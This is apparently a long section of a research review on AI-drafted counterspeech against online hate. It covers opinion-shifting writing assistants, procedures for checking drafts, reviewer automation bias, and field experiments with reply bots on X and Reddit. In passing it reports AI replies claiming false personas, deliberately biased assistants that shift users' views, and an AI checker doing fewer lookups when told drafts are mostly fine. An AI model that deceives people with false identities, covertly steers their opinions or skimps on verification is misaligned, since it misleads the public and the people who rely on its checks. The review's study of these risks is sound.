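Other kinds of help may work better than a ready-made reply. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated summaries improved the quality of people's comments in simulated social media discussions, but people engaged less. The summaries may have improved comments because they informed the writers without supplying a reply.

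### Whose voice do readers hear?

People can feel in control of a text that doesn't sound like them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, and the researchers told participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

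The writers left the AI's version unchanged 77% of the time, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on human review to catch errors. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, AI made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. They also seemed more educated and richer. So the loss of anger that bothered Schmidt and Koch's participants also occurs with ordinary chatbots without counterspeech guidelines.

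The size of the change depended on what the writer gave the model:

| What the model received | Average change in readers' impressions, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A number showing how much the writer agreed with the proposal | 10.5 |
| The writer's reasons as bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| The writer's full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

Schmidt and Koch's co-writing tool requires users to enter ideas so that the reply will be grounded in the users' views, but Röttger and colleagues found that bullet points preserved hardly more of the writer than a number alone did. Revising selected parts of a draft, as in CounterQuill, may preserve more, though they didn't test it.

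In a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

Röttger and colleagues had more success when they generated several drafts and used trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's position, which cut the exaggeration by 55%. But people then preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear, reducing two effects of the AI's text that they had welcomed.

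In another follow-up, AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers more than the writers' own, but only when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. An organization that wants persuasive replies may therefore not want to correct that change.

The person who posts a reply drafted with AI is still responsible for it. One of Schmidt and Koch's participants felt fully responsible for the text "because it was based on my idea", despite not having written every sentence. That is reasonable if the text still expresses the idea, but people who rarely edit may not notice when it doesn't.

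### Does the tool change the writer's mind?

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had biased toward one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph favoring that side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

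For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant typically made a suggestion after the writer paused for two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. People then began judging the suggestion instead of developing their own idea. They still felt in full control, because they could always change the text.

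People were much more likely to include a topic in their essays if they had seen suggestions about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written.

Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, published a larger follow-up with colleagues in March 2026. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant moved almost half a point on a five-point scale toward its position. People who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

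Reading new arguments only partly explained the shift in users' attitudes, because similar suggestions had less influence when people saw them as static text. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided. A counterspeech tool is also one-sided, but its users have usually decided to oppose the post before opening the tool, so their overall opinion may change less. The tool could have more influence on which arguments they use and come to believe.

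As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI. CounterQuill and the tool by Schmidt and Koch both make users do something similar, but neither study measured whether users' opinions changed.

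## What must be checked before a draft is posted?

People often leave a language model's draft unchanged, as most writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did. An organization that posts replies needs someone to check drafts for specific mistakes, because a draft with a serious error can read as smoothly as a good one.

### What can go wrong

The short examples here are again invented, and most involve the town with the pool and the planned refugee hostel.

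A model may draft a reply to a post that was neither hateful nor false. Suppose a resident, shocked by a neighbor's comment, writes, "Did he really call these families vermin?" A detector flags the word "vermin", and the model drafts a reply asking the resident not to dehumanize refugees. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that many of the false alarms from hate speech detectors were posts that mentioned someone else's hate speech.

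Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, cause similar mistakes. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts that members of those groups had labeled. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions, so better instructions may not solve the problem.

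A draft's facts or sources may be wrong. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* examined 29 letters by ChatGPT-5 that argued for kidney patients' treatments. One letter, about a drug that lowers phosphate, cited a trial of an anemia drug. The trial exists, so software that only checked whether sources were real would have passed it. A draft can also mislead by leaving something out. If the pool's log stops on Thursday and the girl swam on Saturday, a reply could quote every number correctly without showing whether the pool affected her eyes.

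An accurate reply can still inflame the discussion if its tone is wrong. "Maybe read the test log before you scare other parents" points to the right evidence, but the parent will probably defend the post instead of opening the log. Obermaier and colleagues warn that AI-written counterspeech can provoke resistance if people find it patronizing.

Some drafts claim an identity or experience that the person posting them doesn't have. "As a mom who swims there every week, I've never had a problem" is a lie if a charity's childless intern posts it. A reviewer looking only for insults and wrong numbers could miss it. In an undisclosed experiment on Reddit, human reviewers let through comments that used false personas.

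A correction can get the facts right and still be politically slanted. For example, "The hostel will cost each household $3, and any decent town can afford that" starts with a figure from the budget and ends with an argument for the hostel. The argument may be fine in an openly persuasive message, but it gives opponents a reason to distrust the figure. The choice of which posts to correct can also be slanted. If a group corrects only false claims by the hostel's opponents, it is campaigning for the hostel even if each reply is accurate.

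A reply can expose personal details, especially if the prompt includes the user's past posts. For example, a reply that says "I know the divorce has been hard on your daughter" might repeat something the parent wrote in another forum and never told the neighbors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a test in which GPT-4 answered messages from teenage patients and the adults acting for them. GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. At a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 replies would include 50 such disclosures.

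Near-identical replies are hard to notice when drafts are checked one at a time. If thirty parents complain about the pool and all of them get the reply "Sorry about your daughter's eyes", including those who only have sons, the group posting the replies looks like a bot network. Obermaier and colleagues also worry about "censorship by noise", where the number of messages drowns out real conversation.

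### Most flagged posts may be harmless

Groups that use software to find posts face a problem of arithmetic. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are hateful. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the hateful posts, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95% of the others. The result is:

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
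| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged posts, or 15%, are hateful. A system that answered all of them automatically would send more than five replies to innocent people for each reply to a hateful post. A person who spent 20 seconds on each flagged post would need about 33 hours to check them all. The detector's specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.1% for half of the flagged posts to be hateful.

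The 1% assumption is realistic for a large platform. Tonneau and colleagues had people label a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. With the same detector, about 3% of flagged posts would be hateful in Kenya and 24% in India.

The detectors they tested did worse than the one in the example. Even the best ones never managed both to find more than half of the hateful tweets and to be right about more than half of the tweets they flagged. Nearly a third of the 50 tweets that these detectors scored as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. This study and Chance and Chang's both tested models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1, and newer ones may be better at reading context. But when hate is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms means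 that a large share of the posts a detector flags won't be hateful.

### The procedure

The table sets out an order for the checks and divides the work between software and people.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the target post | Flag posts and collect the surrounding thread | Read the post in context and decide whether it needs an answer |
| 2. Check each claim against its source | List the claims, test the links and find the relevant passages | Decide whether each passage supports the claim and whether the draft omits something important |
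| 3. Check tone and identity claims | Flag insults, private details and phrases such as "as a mother" | Judge how the reply will come across and confirm that personal statements are true of the person posting |
| 4. Approve or reject | Compare the draft with recent replies and block posting until someone decides | Make the decision and take responsibility for it |
| 5. Log | Save the post, draft, sources, edits, reviewer and decision | Give the reason for a rejection |
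| 6. Monitor replies | Send alerts and filter abuse | Read objections and decide whether to answer |
| 7. Correct or withdraw | Find other replies that used the same wrong fact | Admit the mistake, then edit or remove the reply |

The first check, whether a message needs a reply, should come before the model writes anything. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rest added to what they had to review.

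In the second step, the reviewer should pick out each factual claim in the draft and check it against its source. The better of the two pool drafts makes three claims: last week's chlorine levels were between 1.6 and 2.1, the limit is 3, and the county blames red eyes on chlorine mixed with sweat and urine. The reviewer opens the log for the first claim, the regulation for the second and the county's page for the third. The reviewer also has to check that the log covers the right day and that the limit applies to this kind of pool.

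Software can make checking faster by showing the source passage next to the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files for required information, such as a debtor's address. An assistant that cited the relevant passages improved their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than 25%.

Software is less reliable at finding what is missing from a draft. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Running a draft through two different systems may therefore help, but a person should still compare the reply with its source to see what it leaves out. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would add to that person's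 work.

Automatic tone checks can fail on unfamiliar writing. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* rates the fairness of replies from 1 (swearing and personal attacks) to 3 (respectful). The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.95 for fairness on replies similar to its training data, but the same type of classifier scored 0.38 when it was trained only on replies by experts and tested on replies from Twitter. The researchers didn't test whether readers responded better to highly rated replies.

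Obermaier and colleagues suggest reading the message aloud or imagining sending it to a beloved family member, which can expose a sneer that looked harmless on the screen. For the identity check, which is simpler, the reviewer can ask the person who will post the reply whether each statement about "I" or "we" is true. If nobody can answer, the statement must be removed.

The person who approves a draft shouldn't benefit from approving it, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). For example, a campaign manager with a target of 500 replies a week has a reason to approve weak ones. On X, a crowd of raters decides whether to show a Community Note.

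Some problems are visible in the log but not in a single draft. Similarity scores can pick out repeated wording, and a monthly count by topic and political side can show whether the group corrects only its opponents. Because the log contains information about the people who wrote the posts, the group should limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries.

After the reply is posted, someone has to monitor the responses. Tools such as Instagram's Hidden Words can filter abusive comments so that volunteers don't have to read them, but they may also hide valid objections. For example, "Learn to read, idiot, that log is from last year" is abusive but might be right, so someone should look through the filtered comments from time to time.

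If the objection is right, quietly deleting the reply leaves everyone who read it with the wrong information. A correction in the same thread will reach at least some of them. Deletion makes more sense when the reply exposed a private detail, because a correction would draw attention to the detail. If the group wrongly accused someone of hate, it owes that person an apology.

### Why reviewers miss errors

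Review reduces the number of bad replies but doesn't eliminate them. If 2% of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, 200 drafts are bad. Reviewers who catch 80% of them stop 160, and the other 40 are posted. Better drafts can help as much as better reviewers. Halving the error rate to 1% would reduce the number of bad replies posted from 40 to 20, and so would raising the catch rate to 90%.

In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Preum, one of the researchers, warns against leaving doctors to play "AI janitor", cleaning up AI mistakes. Adapting the AI to how each doctor communicates improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

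The 80% catch rate in the calculation may be too high because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A reviewer may accept a false statement by the AI, or miss a problem because the AI didn't mention it.

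Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people catch different kinds of mistakes. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to find, even though the rules were on every screen.

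Errors in replies are often this harder kind, such as citing a real chlorine limit that applies to a different type of pool. If reviewers caught only 31% of the 200 bad drafts in the calculation, 138 would be posted.

Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. In public replies, missing an error usually does more harm than rejecting a good draft, so it makes sense to let reviewers reject a draft with one click and leave the rewriting for later.

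Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research finding that people's early experience with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. One obvious mistake at the start may not be enough to keep reviewers alert.

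Beck and colleagues' participants checked only ten figures each, but a counterspeech reviewer may read drafts for months. The best recent evidence on reviewing over long periods comes from programmers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell.

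The reviewers may have become careless, or the AI's code may have improved. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less, but their study didn't measure the code's quality. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to code waiting in a queue. A group that wants to know how carefully its reviewers read should therefore record how long each reviewer has a draft open, not just the time between draft and decision.

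*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists warning signs of fatigue, including review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else recheck long runs of approvals. A group can also use Litvak's method of adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue, as long as the software prevents anyone from posting them. The share of these drafts that reviewers catch gives a direct estimate of the catch rate, which the calculation above assumed to be 80%.

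Replacing the reviewer with a second AI doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries drafted by a smaller model and could look up the original figures. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. But when the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the real 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups. An AI checker needs a required number of checks and a prompt that doesn't imply the drafts are usually fine.

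### What wrong verdicts did to readers

An early experiment shows the harm an unreliable check can do once people see it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks written by people, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), and others could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

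ChatGPT was much better at recognizing false headlines than true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline was 12.8 percentage points lower among people who had to see the fact-check than among those who saw none. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief in it was 9.1 points higher. Readers may have taken "It is possible that..." as mild support, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. Unsure verdicts also increased willingness to share false headlines by 9.8 points. The one benefit was an 11.1-point increase in willingness to share true headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as true.

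Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, measured as the percentage of true headlines they believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised this difference by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

GPT-3.5 could not look up recent news in this experiment, and current models are far better, so the specific error rates are out of date. A reviewer can still learn from how readers reacted. If the reviewer can't settle a claim from the sources, posting a vague correction may be worse than posting none.

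More recent tools can fail in the opposite direction, by accepting misleading claims. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) had people check claims in data-driven articles with the help of an AI tool. The tool was right in 44 of 45 verdicts on accurate claims but only 12 of 29 on misleading ones, most of which it passed as verified. Its users did little better on the misleading claims, getting 15 of 29 right. A reviewer who relied on such a tool would often approve a draft that contained misleading claims.

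One remedy is for the reviewer to record a verdict on each claim before seeing the AI's, and for a second person to review the draft if the two verdicts differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses DeVerna and colleagues' data, reports that accuracy improves when people and AI judge independently and someone combines the results afterward.

### The bidt report's recommendations

Obermaier and colleagues' report, which the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) published in May 2026, came out of a workshop for researchers, counterspeech organizations and people from the tech industry. Its recommendations are these experts' joint judgment, and they acknowledge that few studies have tested AI-written replies on real users.

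They advise counterspeakers to use AI as a "machine in the loop" that supports their judgment without dictating what they say. They also tell counterspeakers to expect bias in themselves, because people tend to trust AI's recommendations even when they know it makes mistakes, and tend to think that only others fall for misinformation.

The report proposes using AI to help with logical or calming replies and to point out contradictions patiently, while people express empathy, show solidarity with those under attack and stand up for the norms of the discussion. One reason is that people in one study rated AI-generated content as less empathetic than human writing. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers several studies in which AI-written replies to patients, particularly those by GPT-4, scored well on empathy. The stronger argument for leaving solidarity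 to people may be that a message of support means more when someone has chosen to send it.

The experts ask developers to work with social scientists, community managers and regular counterspeakers, and to stop models from putting persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. They want regular independent audits and better training data in more languages. They also ask researchers to find out which kinds of hate speech do the most harm and which replies work, including outside Europe and North America.

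The report's main recommendations for lawmakers are a uniform legal definition of hate speech, a formal role for civil society groups in regulation, and strict enforcement of the audit and data-access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. It also recommends transparent procedures and protection of fundamental rights wherever AI monitors what people write. A legal definition would help platforms decide what to remove, but counterspeakers would still have to decide which posts deserve a reply, because much of the hostility they answer is lawful.

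## Do AI-written replies change how toxic users behave?

Two large field experiments have tested whether AI-written messages make toxic users behave better, one with public replies on X and the other with private conversations on Reddit. The messages did not significantly reduce toxic behavior in either experiment, and one kind of AI-written reply on X may have done harm.

### Replies to hateful posts on X

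In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether a reply written for a specific post works better than a stock reply. In June and July 2024 they searched X for slurs, names of religious groups and words such as "nazi" and "parasite", then read the results and kept the posts they judged hateful. They left out reposts, replies, likely bots and people who rarely posted. The final sample was 2,664 users, after they removed accounts that X had suspended or whose privacy settings had changed, and 15 people who opted out.

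Each user was in one of five randomly assigned conditions:

- no reply (the control group)
- a generic appeal to empathy
- a generic warning about consequences
- an appeal to empathy that AI wrote for that post
- a warning that AI wrote for that post

The researchers prepared five versions of each generic message. One appeal included the line "Imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love", and one warning was that employers, relatives and friends may see what people post.

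Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, wrote the contextualized replies. Its prompt was to work out why the post was harmful, consider either the feelings of the people attacked or the consequences for the poster, and answer in 30 to 40 words. After one user cursed Islam, the model replied that such speech can lead to violence against Muslims and "can also damage your personal and professional reputation".

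People ran the accounts that sent the replies, and they checked each message for tone, bias and cultural sensitivity. The accounts had unisex English names and were at least three months old. They also posted remarks about sunsets and shared content from NASA and ESPN to look natural. Users learned that they were in an experiment only when the researchers told them afterward.

Two weeks after the reply, the researchers checked whether the user had deleted the original post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's posts from those two weeks. One classifier counted the hateful ones, and Google's Perspective tool scored how toxic the posts were compared with the user's earlier ones. These are the averages before any statistical adjustment:

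| Reply | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts over two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes, and only two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant after they adjusted for users' earlier behavior and account details. Generic warnings reduced hateful posts by about 1.03 per user over the two weeks (p = 0.022). AI-written empathetic replies made users 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the original post (p = 0.035).

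The second result may be due more to empathy than to AI. Generic empathy lowered deletion by nearly as much, 2.62 points, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Another six tests compared AI-written replies with generic ones of the same type. Two were significant, both in favor of the generic replies. Users who received an AI-written warning later published 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 points more after AI-written empathetic replies than after generic ones (p = 0.048). But neither type of AI-written reply differed significantly from no reply on the same measure.

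That makes 18 tests. If the replies had no effect, about one test would be expected to look significant by chance. Four did, but none would survive a standard correction for that many tests. Bär and colleagues also examined whether subscribers to X Premium, whose posts X promotes, reacted differently. AI-written empathy appeared to have worse effects on subscribers than on other users, for both hateful posts and toxicity. In the model that included such differences, the gap between AI-written and generic warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

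The evidence that AI-written replies backfire is therefore weak. The replies also brought no significant improvement on any of the three outcomes, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The researchers consider this unlikely because their sample was larger than those in earlier experiments, but each condition had only about 530 users. Gennaro and colleagues found that human-written messages raised deletions by 3.6 points. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would miss an effect that large nearly half the time.

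Some of the target posts were also odd choices. One read "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI", and the model replied that the label was disrespectful to people who suffered under the real Nazis. Under the United Nations definition the researchers cite, hate speech attacks people for part of their identity, such as religion or ethnicity. An insult to a politician doesn't fit that definition, and someone lectured about hate for posting one may just be annoyed.

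The experiment gave Llama 3 only the post, without the thread or the user's history. It therefore doesn't show whether replies that draw on both, like some of those Cima and colleagues tested, would change behavior.

### Private conversations on Reddit

A single public reply gives its target little chance to explain, object or reconsider. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried private conversations instead. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits (Reddit communities), and seven agreed to take part, ranging from r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000 members, to r/aww, with 37 million.

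Between August 2023 and April 2024, a bot messaged 7,393 people. Each had posted a comment that moderators had removed and Perspective had scored as highly toxic. The bot said that it was a bot designed by university researchers and asked whether the person wanted to talk. Nobody was paid, and 893 people (12%) agreed.

After 893 users had agreed to talk, the researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to a conversation and the other 340 to a control group that heard nothing more. A difference in the groups' later behavior therefore could not come from one group being more willing to talk.

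In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version then explained why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third appealed to the community's rules and norms. Many participants defended themselves or found the bot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

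For the second wave, the researchers made the bot more casual and told it not to dwell on specific comments. It began by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of. The invitation no longer mentioned the removed comment.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| People who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
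| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

The gentler approach may have improved the conversations, but the milder invitation also drew a smaller share of people, who may already have been more reflective. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two waves, so the table can't separate these explanations.

Over both waves, 21% of conversations included some self-reflection and 21% some hostility. A typical conversation had three messages from each side over about 21 minutes, but some were quite personal. One participant described being lonely, asking for help online and responding to rejection with "pent-up anger and sadness". Another promised to try to spread less toxicity. Reflection didn't always involve regret. One person enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard" without any real repercussions.

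Foote and colleagues then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured average toxicity, the share of toxic comments and the number of comments, both across Reddit and in the community where the removal happened. They also checked whether moderators removed anything else and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. No version of the bot significantly changed any of these outcomes.

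The experiment can rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. In the first wave, people who talked to the bot were 2.4 percentage points less likely than the control group to have another comment removed, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.2 points less likely to 8.4 points more likely. In the second wave, they were 0.2 points more likely, with an interval from 8.0 points less likely to 8.5 points more likely. A true reduction of five points would fit both results, and moderators might well consider that worthwhile because automated conversations cost little.

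### Good conversations, unchanged behavior

Apologies and good intentions did not lead to better behavior. The researchers tested whether this was because the conversations improved some people's behavior but irritated others into behaving worse, so that the effects canceled out. The results count against this explanation, because people who had reflective conversations did not change in a meaningfully different way from those who hadn't, and the same was true for hostile conversations.

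They favor another explanation, that the people who reflected were rarely toxic anyway and so had little to improve. As partial support, they report that people who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to turn hostile toward the bot. But the model behind that finding explains only about 5% of the variation in hostility, and earlier toxicity did not significantly predict who would reflect. The sample as a whole also had plenty of room to improve, since the regression estimates imply that roughly 60–70% of the control group had at least one more comment removed within four weeks.

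The data fit both remaining explanations. Participants may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have been sincere but slipped back into old habits the next time someone provoked them. A survey of their attitudes might have helped, but the researchers measured only behavior. Many participants already knew that their comments were toxic, and some felt that the other person had deserved it. A bot that explains why a comment was hurtful doesn't address their reasons for writing it.

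The conversations looked much better in the second wave than in the first, but in both waves users' later behavior was no different from the control group's. Anyone who runs such a bot should therefore not count apologies in the transcripts as successes.

### Effects on readers and on other habits

Replying to a hateful post might affect how other people respond to it, even if the reply doesn't change the person who posted it. For *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 replies by GPT-4 under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Their system retrieved information from a small collection of trusted articles. Human reviewers checked all 1,282 drafts and rejected 406, most often because the tweet wasn't hateful.

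The researchers then measured how many likes the hateful tweets received per view. Among tweets that started a thread and had at least ten more views, the rate fell from about 3.5 likes per 100 views to 2.7, a drop of 23%. When they counted only tweets with at least 100 more views, the drop was 8% and not significant. They also didn't find a significant effect on hateful tweets that were themselves replies. Only one of the four overlapping comparisons was significant, so the effect on readers is uncertain, and the study didn't measure what the users who posted the tweets did next.

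A newer experiment applies the same idea to propaganda. *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, describes a system that finds pro-Russian posts in English on X soon after they appear and replies to a random selection of them. Several AI agents with different roles repeatedly revise the prompts that produce the replies, to make the replies more persuasive, emotionally engaging and likely to be shared. The researchers planned to compare likes, reposts and views for posts that received a reply and posts that did not. The experiment was still running when they submitted their abstract to the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), so the abstract contains no results. The comparison would show whether the replies slowed the spread of the posts, but not whether anyone stopped believing or posting them.

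Changing a more harmless habit has also proved difficult. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues ran 28 Twitter bots with realistic names and headshots for two weeks in early 2023 (*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, 2024). The experiment included 28,457 users who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle, some of them in a control group. When a user outside the control group tweeted about one of these subjects, a bot replied with a remark written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, such as "He's the best player in the league". The bot added a link to a news site and a suggestion to follow that outlet.

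Among the 11,254 users with complete data, those who received replies followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Bots with female names and pictures also led people to like slightly more news posts. The replies had no significant effect on sharing news, or on posting or liking political content. The increase in likes was significant only among people who already tweeted about politics, so the bots did little for those who didn't, the group it was most important to reach.

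### What bystanders made of a labeled bot

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied how bystanders react when a bot replies to hateful posts. They built a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each participant read eight hateful posts, each with a reply from "Civilbot", which was labelled as part of the platform. GPT-5 had written the replies, and two researchers had checked that each followed its assigned strategy.

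Participants gave Civilbot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found its arguments shallow, formulaic or irrelevant. Replies that used facts and reasoning scored higher than emotional ones, especially when the tone was friendly. Expressions of solidarity could sound insincere coming from software. One participant said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words."

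After reading the replies, participants were only slightly more confident about countering hate and slightly more willing to join in. No comparison group read the posts without a reply, so even these small changes may have come from answering the same questions twice. The interviews suggest that a bot can affect bystanders in at least four ways:

| | Bystander becomes more likely to speak | Bystander becomes less likely to speak |
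|---|---|---|
| Bot replies well | The reply supplies an argument to build on | The bot has already dealt with it |
| Bot replies badly | Someone has to correct the bot | If even the AI fails, why try? |

Real effects in opposite directions could therefore average out to nearly zero. A platform that wants more people to speak up would need to know which of these reactions is most common among its own users, and it can't learn that from 52 interviews. Some participants were happy just to "like" the bot's reply, which let them oppose the hateful post without risking an argument.

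### Why were the effects so weak?

Bär and colleagues suggest that one reply may not be enough. The Reddit experiment shows that having a conversation instead doesn't guarantee a better result, even though conversations with AI have changed people's stated beliefs in surveys. But the Reddit conversations were usually short and happened only once. Repeating a message over weeks or months may matter more than making one exchange longer.

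The best evidence that repeating a message helps comes from a campaign that didn't use AI-written text. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate on X. For 20 weeks, X showed some of them a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted better behavior. The ads reached 46% of the people assigned to see them, about 50 times each on average. Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the assigned group compared with the control group, and by an estimated 5.5% among the people reached. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. Total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so the ads may have led people to post less of everything. The campaign also differed from a bot's reply in its format, its famous messengers and its timing, since the ads didn't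 respond to anything the user had just written. Any of these differences, rather than repetition, could explain the result. The news bots could reply to the same person every day and still achieved little, although most people they answered received only a few replies.

Bär and colleagues also suggest that people recognize AI-written text and resent it. But they didn't ask users whether they had noticed, and their AI-written replies differed from the generic ones in content as well as authorship. Recognition also can't explain why empathetic replies written by humans did almost as badly. On Reddit, everyone knew they were talking to a bot, and some confided in it anyway. A direct test would send everyone the same message and tell only some of them that AI wrote it.

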